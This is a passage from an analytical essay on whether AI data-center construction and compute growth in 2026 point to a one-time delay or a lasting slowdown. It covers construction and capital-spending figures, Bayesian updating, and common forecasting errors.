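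Construction starts are therefore a better measure. CBRE reports that total supply in these markets grew by 33.7% to 10.9 gigawatts in the year to mid-2026, which means builders finished about 2.7 gigawatts. Since the amount under construction also grew by 2.2 gigawatts, they must have started about 5 gigawatts, or 1.8 times as much as they finished (author's arithmetic, assuming no projects dropped out). Longer build times alone can't explain that gap. Completions should rise over the next two years unless many of these projects stall.

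CBRE's figures also leave out most of the boom because they count only wholesale data centers in eight established markets. Its competitor JLL counts all of North America, including sites that cloud companies build for themselves.

| Source and date | What it counts | Under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February 2026 | Large sites worldwide, announced since 2024 and due in 2026 | 5 GW |
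| CBRE, end of 2025 | Wholesale sites in eight North American markets | 6 GW |
| CBRE, mid-2026 | The same eight markets | 7.5 GW |
| JLL, early 2026 | All of North America | over 35 GW |
| JLL, mid-2026 | All of North America | 66 GW |

GlobeSt (2026) gives JLL's earlier figure, and *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (Steele, 2026) gives the later one. The fall that CBRE recorded in 2025 was about 0.4 gigawatts, or 1% of JLL's total. The share of construction in newer areas such as West Texas and Ohio rose from 64% to 77% between JLL's two reports, so a forecaster who watched only the eight older markets would have underestimated growth.

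A near doubling in about six months is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, though part of the increase may come from work starting on a few very large campuses that will take years to fill. Both firms also earn money from data center deals, which gives them a reason to report good news, but they would have that reason every year.

Figures for 2027 need similar care. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites a report that 6.3 of the 21.5 gigawatts announced for 2027 were under construction in spring 2026. Many data centers take 12 to 18 months to build, so developers still had time to start most of the rest. The 6.3 gigawatts was also slightly more than Sightline had found under construction for 2026.

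Announcements are the least useful part of this record. The research firm Wood Mackenzie, cited by Uptime Institute, estimates that new American project announcements fell from 49 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 in the fourth. Even the lower figure was about four times the capacity Sightline counted as opening worldwide that whole year, so announcements could fall much further before developers ran out of projects.

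### Spending plans and unused chips

Spending plans cover a longer period than most construction records. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year.

Microsoft's spending is a clear example of a slip, in which spending moves back a few months and then resumes. Microsoft had planned to spend $50 billion in the quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because cloud companies were late to deliver some of the computing capacity it rents from them. It cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, to $170 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that part of the late capacity would arrive in the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.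 The delay also shows that rented capacity could run late despite SemiAnalysis's confident June forecast.

Spending plans for 2027 support the same conclusion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend over $300 billion, compared with about $200 billion in 2026. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49x a year, that will buy at least 2.2 times as much new compute as in 2026 (author's arithmetic). This is a little below the 2.5x trend for worldwide additions, but it assumes Alphabet spends only $300 billion.

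The evidence about later years is less reassuring. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then fall in fiscal 2029, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. The largest companies also have less cash to spare. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they brought in during the third quarter, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. If lenders refused to cover such gaps, companies would cut their spending plans and compute growth would slow.

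No large operator publishes how many chips it has in storage, so this indicator remains mostly theoretical. A forecaster can look for indirect signs, such as chip purchases that outpace new buildings. At Microsoft, chips and other short-lived equipment made up about 75% of capital spending in the latest quarter, up from half a year earlier. Microsoft could be accumulating unused chips or filling buildings it has already paid for. Revenue from its Azure cloud business rose 48% over the year, which suggests that most of the chips are in use. The Week's *Data centers* quotes a columnist's warning that companies could end up with more chips than they can house. That warning is a prediction, and chip makers hadn't reported a problem.

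### Lead times and shared causes

Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted lead times of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas, and 3 to 5 years for one transformer part. Most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, but they find that waits have stabilized somewhat over the past year. Steady waits don't lower the growth rate, so this finding is evidence for a one-time delay rather than slower growth.

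CBRE found that fitting out a finished building for a tenant now takes several months instead of weeks, and that converting it from air to liquid cooling can add more than six months. If the waits rose only once, when hotter chips arrived, this is a one-time delay. The waits would slow growth only if each new generation of chips required an even longer conversion.

Local opposition may be a worsening cause of delays shared across projects. Fortune (2026) reports that the research project Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026. Active opposition groups increased from 396 to 833 in the same quarter. In Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026), the researchers call this a "structural shift" rather than a passing spike.

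Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that opponents mostly stop projects that existed only on paper. Maine nearly banned large data centers, for example, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. Developers have also proposed many more projects, so a rising number of blocked projects doesn't prove that a larger share fail. Even so, CBRE now considers local approval as important as power in choosing a site, and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate. Opposition is therefore evidence for a slowdown, but only modest evidence until it starts to stop projects that have financing and equipment.

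Financing became a second shared cause of delays in the autumn. *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*, a Hindustan Times article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week in October 2026. SB Energy, which needs $174 billion to meet its commitments and has yet to finish a data center, postponed its stock market listing. One executive said that investors and lenders had become much less willing to finance data centers.

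The financing squeeze is the strongest evidence from 2026 for a slowdown, because a squeeze affects many sites at once and also reduces orders for later years. For now, it mainly affects newer developers, while the four largest buyers have kept their budgets almost unchanged. But The Week reports that first-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline, so their problems could spread to the companies that rent from them.

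### A forecast with two possible paths

A forecaster who can't yet tell which explanation is right can give each a probability and update it as evidence arrives. Suppose that the forecaster starts with a 70% chance of a six-month slip and a 30% chance that growth has fallen to 3x. Then it turns out that projects due in 2027 are running later than those due in 2026. The forecaster judges that this had a 60% chance of happening in a slowdown and a 20% chance after a slip, so it is three times likelier in a slowdown. The new probability of a slowdown is

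0.3 × 3 / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) = 56%.

Evidence should change the forecast only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. If a headline that 40% of projects are late is equally likely under a one-time delay and slower growth, the probability of slower growth should stay at 30%. Evidence twice as likely under a one-time delay would lower it to 18%.

Counting the same evidence more than once can greatly distort a forecast. If the forecaster read three articles based on one survey and treated each as separate evidence with a ratio of three, the probability of a slowdown would rise to 92% instead of 56% (author's arithmetic). Sightline's 2026 estimate appeared in at least three outlets.

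The two paths soon lead to very different amounts of compute.

| | After four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Original trend | 256 | 65,536 |
| Six-month slip | 128 | 32,768 |
| Growth of 3x a year | 81 | 6,561 |
| Average, 30% chance of slowdown | 114 | 24,906 |
| Average, 56% chance of slowdown | 102 | 18,027 |

*Compute as a multiple of its starting level. Author's arithmetic.*

After four years, the slip leaves 1.6 times as much compute as the slowdown. This gap is small compared with other uncertainties, so an average of about 100 summarizes both paths fairly. After eight years, the gap is a factor of five. The average of 18,027 is 45% below the higher path and 2.7 times the lower one, so it describes neither well.

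The forecast for year eight has two peaks, one for each path. Suppose compute on either path varies around its central value with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOMs, or a factor of about 1.6. If the chance of a slowdown is 56%, compute has a 21% chance of ending up within a factor of 1.25 of the slowdown path, a 16% chance of ending up that close to the slip path, and only a 10% chance of ending up that close to the average. For about the first six years, the forecast has a single peak (author's arithmetic).

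The median has a different problem, which is that it drops abruptly when the slowdown becomes more likely than the slip. If we ignore the scatter around each path, it falls from 32,768 to 6,561 at that point, so evidence that raised the slowdown's probability from 49% to 51% would cut the forecast by 80%.

Publishing both paths with their probabilities is clearer than publishing their average. A utility that built for the average would have little more than half the power it needed on the higher path and nearly three times too much on the lower (author's arithmetic, assuming power needs grow in proportion to compute). If it knew both paths, it could build for the lower one and secure land and permits for the higher. The forecaster should also leave some probability for a full catch-up, and for a slip followed by slower growth.

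### Two opposite errors

One common error is to treat each new shortfall as a one-time delay. Suppose growth has fallen to 3x a year, but each year the forecaster lowers the starting point to match the latest data and assumes 4x growth from then on. The forecast for year eight begins at 65,536 times the initial level and falls to 49,152 after one year, 36,864 after two and 20,736 after four, when it is still more than three times too high (author's arithmetic).

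Every revision lowers the forecast by 25%. A good forecast should be about as likely to rise as to fall, so repeated cuts are evidence of a slowdown. To notice them, a forecaster has to keep the original dates and compare each delivery with those. Project Jupiter, for example, is more than a year behind its first date, even though it is on schedule by its latest one.

The opposite error is to mistake a one-time delay for a slower growth rate. If a developer whose compute grows 4x a year loses six months, its compute will only double that year. A forecaster who extends that 2x rate would predict 16 times the starting level after four years, but if 4x growth resumes after the delay, the actual level will be 128 times. After eight years, the forecast would be 256 times the starting level and the actual level 32,768 times, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of 128 (author's arithmetic).

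A forecaster who extended the 2025 decline in CBRE's figures for another six months would have predicted 5.8 gigawatts under construction in mid-2026 (author's arithmetic), but the actual figure was 7.5. Power-related delays had caused the decline, and nothing in the record suggested that the delays would grow by the same amount every year.
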